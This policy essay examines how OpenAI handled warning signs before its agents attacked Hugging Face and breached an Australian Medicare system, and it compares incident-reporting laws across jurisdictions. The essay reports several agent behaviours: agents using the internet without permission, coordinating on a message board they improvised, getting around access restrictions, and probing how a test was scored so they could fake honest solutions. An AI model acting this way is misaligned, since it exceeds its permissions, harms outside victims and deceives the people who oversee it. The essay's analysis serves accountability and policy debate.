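OpenAI had several chances to act before the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes two of them. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission and exchanging messages on a board they had improvised. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged related activity, but the staff on duty decided they did not need to stop the test.

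A third chance came on 4 July, when the agents' activity crashed one of the company's internal services. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the security team repaired the service and allowed the tests to resume. The managers who handled the problem did not know about the message board their colleagues had seen in May. Within days, the agents had built a new one and used it to organise the attack.

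The failure resembles the one before Three Mile Island, where a warning from the Davis-Besse plant stalled inside the company that had designed the reactor. In both cases, some employees had seen the problem in time, and no government censor was stopping them from reporting it.

The public learned of these warnings after it learned of the attack. The first unauthorised internet access on OpenAI's timeline was on 26 May, and the company described the agents' earlier behaviour at a security conference on 5 August, 71 days later. Nobody outside OpenAI had been harmed in May, so no victim could have announced the incidents sooner, and they were the easiest to keep secret. They were also the most valuable to publish, if learning from small failures helps prevent large ones.

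### How the explanation changed

On 21 July, OpenAI said that its agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test of their hacking skills. The company then asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. They reported on 26 August that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, and were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could appear to have solved the problems honestly.

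The better explanation took 36 days to appear, compared with five years or more for Chernobyl. It matters for safety because a company that thinks its agents are looking for answers might hide the answers more carefully, which would do little to stop agents trying to deceive the scorer.

But OpenAI decided what the investigators could examine. It gave them about 1,300 records of the agents' activity, including their written reasoning, and asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, so they could not judge how the company had handled the warnings in May and June. Forlini also notes that OpenAI did not publish the exact instructions it had given the agents. METR praised the arrangement as a precedent. It was more independent than Britain's inquiry after Windscale, in which the operator investigated itself, but less independent than the commission President Carter appointed after Three Mile Island,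 because OpenAI could have refused any investigation.

Hugging Face published its own technical account on 29 July, four weeks before OpenAI did. A victim with that much expertise is a useful check on a developer, but most victims will be more like the Australian agency. Even Hugging Face had trouble analysing the attack, because the commercial AI models it tried first refused to process the malicious code. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open model from a Chinese company.

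### What governments did

Australia's parliament had set up a committee on AI in August, before the Medicare breach became public. The committee questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Altman did not appear (Pearlman 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). The company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said staff could now stop training if a model used the internet when it should not.

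A week later, the committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report on safety and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Xinhua is China's state news agency, so readers in China could learn about an American company's failure and the Australian response. The emails that revealed the delays on both sides came out in November because Senator Fatima Payman had asked for them.

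Sen's argument relies on these mechanisms, which produced information that neither OpenAI nor the government had volunteered. They have not yet led to a law. On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate government review. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) reports that he promised mandatory reporting, a regulator that can impose large penalties, and legislation in 2027. But EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review only asks officials to consider a reporting deadline, and sets no rule or start date.

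OpenAI is unlikely to face any penalty for the Medicare breach. HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no existing law, and that the police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Albanese called the breach minor. Australians could not vote out a company based in another country, and their government could not easily compel it. Australia's influence came mostly from the company's wish to do business there.

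In the United States, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in late August over the Hugging Face attack, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents. On 30 September, an official confirmed to Reuters that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. That investigation reportedly began before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so the attack probably did not prompt it.

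### Pauses that the companies chose

The companies acted faster than the governments. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI locked away the model behind it and postponed the release of its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. It also paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It began releasing Astra on 3 September, about six weeks after admitting that its agents were responsible for the attack. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

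We can't tell how much of this was due to public pressure. OpenAI gave two reasons for strengthening its safeguards, the attack and Astra's capabilities, and it might have slowed down for the second reason alone. No regulator ordered either company to stop, and each decided the length and scope of its pause.

The repairs were also incomplete. On 20 September, less than four weeks after OpenAI described its improved safeguards, another of its agents got around restrictions on internet access during training. The Press Trust of India reported that the company then paused most work in which its most capable models use tools. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests. A safety system should lead a company to stop a release when its own tests give it reason to, but a rival that runs weaker tests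 would have less reason to stop.

### Who has to report an incident

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they currently decide whether to notify a victim, and that they would welcome a law requiring them to do so. Some other governments already have reporting rules, but these differ in who must report and what counts as an incident.

| Place | Who reports what | Deadline | In force |
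|---|---|---|---|
| European Union (AI Act) | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models report serious incidents, such as deaths or major disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days | August 2025 |
| California (SB 53) | Developers of the most advanced models report critical safety incidents, mostly those involving death, injury or catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | January 2026 |
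| New York (RAISE Act) | Similar to California | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| China (cybersecurity incident measures) | Network operators report serious cybersecurity incidents, whatever caused them | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most others | November 2025 |

China's deadlines are by far the shortest, but the duty to report falls on the organisation whose network is affected. These rules would require a Chinese hospital to report a serious break-in by an AI agent, but probably would not require a developer to report that its agent had broken into a foreign hospital.

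The Western laws place the duty on the developer, but they were written for much worse events than those of 2026. Nobody was hurt in the Medicare breach, so it would probably not have qualified in California. California also covers models that deceive their developers to escape control, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A lawyer could argue that the Hugging Face attack fits that description. The EU's law largely exempts research and testing before a model's release, and the model that drove the attack was an internal prototype.

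If California's 15-day rule had applied to the Medicare breach, the period would have begun when OpenAI discovered the breach. Counting from 12 August, the company would have had to report by 27 August, two weeks before it wrote to Australia. The rule would not have shortened the first 54 days, when OpenAI did not know about the breach. A strict penalty for late reporting could even discourage companies from searching their records, since a company that never searches has nothing to report. Australia's review suggests some protection from penalties for companies that report in time, which would reduce this problem.

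None of these four sets of rules requires a developer to tell the public. In California, reports go to the state's emergency services office, which will publish only anonymous summaries. The authorities could know about an incident within days while the public might not find out for years, much as the Soviet ministry knew about Leningrad when the public did not. Legislators and journalists can press for more information in California, but mostly can't in China.

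Older laws already cover some incidents. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) describes a case in which an AI agent allegedly logged in to a system, found a flaw and reached personal data. European data protection law generally gives an organisation 72 hours to report a breach of personal data, whether the intruder is a person or a program. This rule would not have covered a breach like the Medicare one, where the agent apparently took no personal information.

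### What is known about China

At least one incident has come to light in China. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical paper by researchers linked to the technology company Alibaba, describes how an agent they were training connected to an outside computer and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency, though nobody had asked it to. Alibaba's own security system flagged the activity. The researchers chose to publish the incident, though only in a short passage of a long paper about how they built the agent. The account named no outside victim and embarrassed no official, so it is weak evidence of whether a company would reveal something like the Hugging Face attack.

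China's main guidance on AI safety is the AI Safety Governance Framework, whose second version came out in September 2025. It recommends that developers and the government share information about threats and prepare for emergencies. The framework is advisory, so companies don't have to follow this advice unless a separate law requires it.

The China AI Safety and Development Association has no power to enforce the framework either. It links existing institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and companies have no duty to report incidents to it. An investigator would need help from a regulator or the police to get records from a Chinese developer.

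The public warnings by Yi Zeng and Andrew Yao are about what AI might do in the future, so outsiders can't learn from them what has already happened inside Chinese companies.

### Why a short list proves little

The American companies' list of incidents is much longer than the Chinese companies' list, but this could happen even if their systems were equally dangerous. Suppose developers in countries A and B each have 20 incidents a year, and victims notice and trace two in each country. A's developers search their records, find half of the other 18 and publish them, while B's publish nothing. The public record then contains 11 incidents from A and two from B. Even if A had only ten incidents and victims traced one, the record would contain five or six from A, more than twice as many as from B.

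The short Chinese list has other possible explanations. Chinese companies may run fewer agents capable of breaking into real systems, or test them on a smaller scale. Some may not monitor their agents closely enough to notice incidents. Foreign researchers may also miss reports published only in Chinese. We can't tell from the number of disclosed incidents which of these explanations is right, or how much secrecy contributes.

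Even the American list is incomplete, especially for recent months. If an agent broke into a government website on 1 December 2026 and the news took as long to come out as it did in the Medicare case, the public would hear about it in March 2027. So an autumn with few or no reported incidents would be weak evidence that the new safeguards work. Better evidence would be how many agent runs each company had reviewed, how many break-ins it had found, and how long it took to discover each one. No country in the table requires companies to publish those figures.
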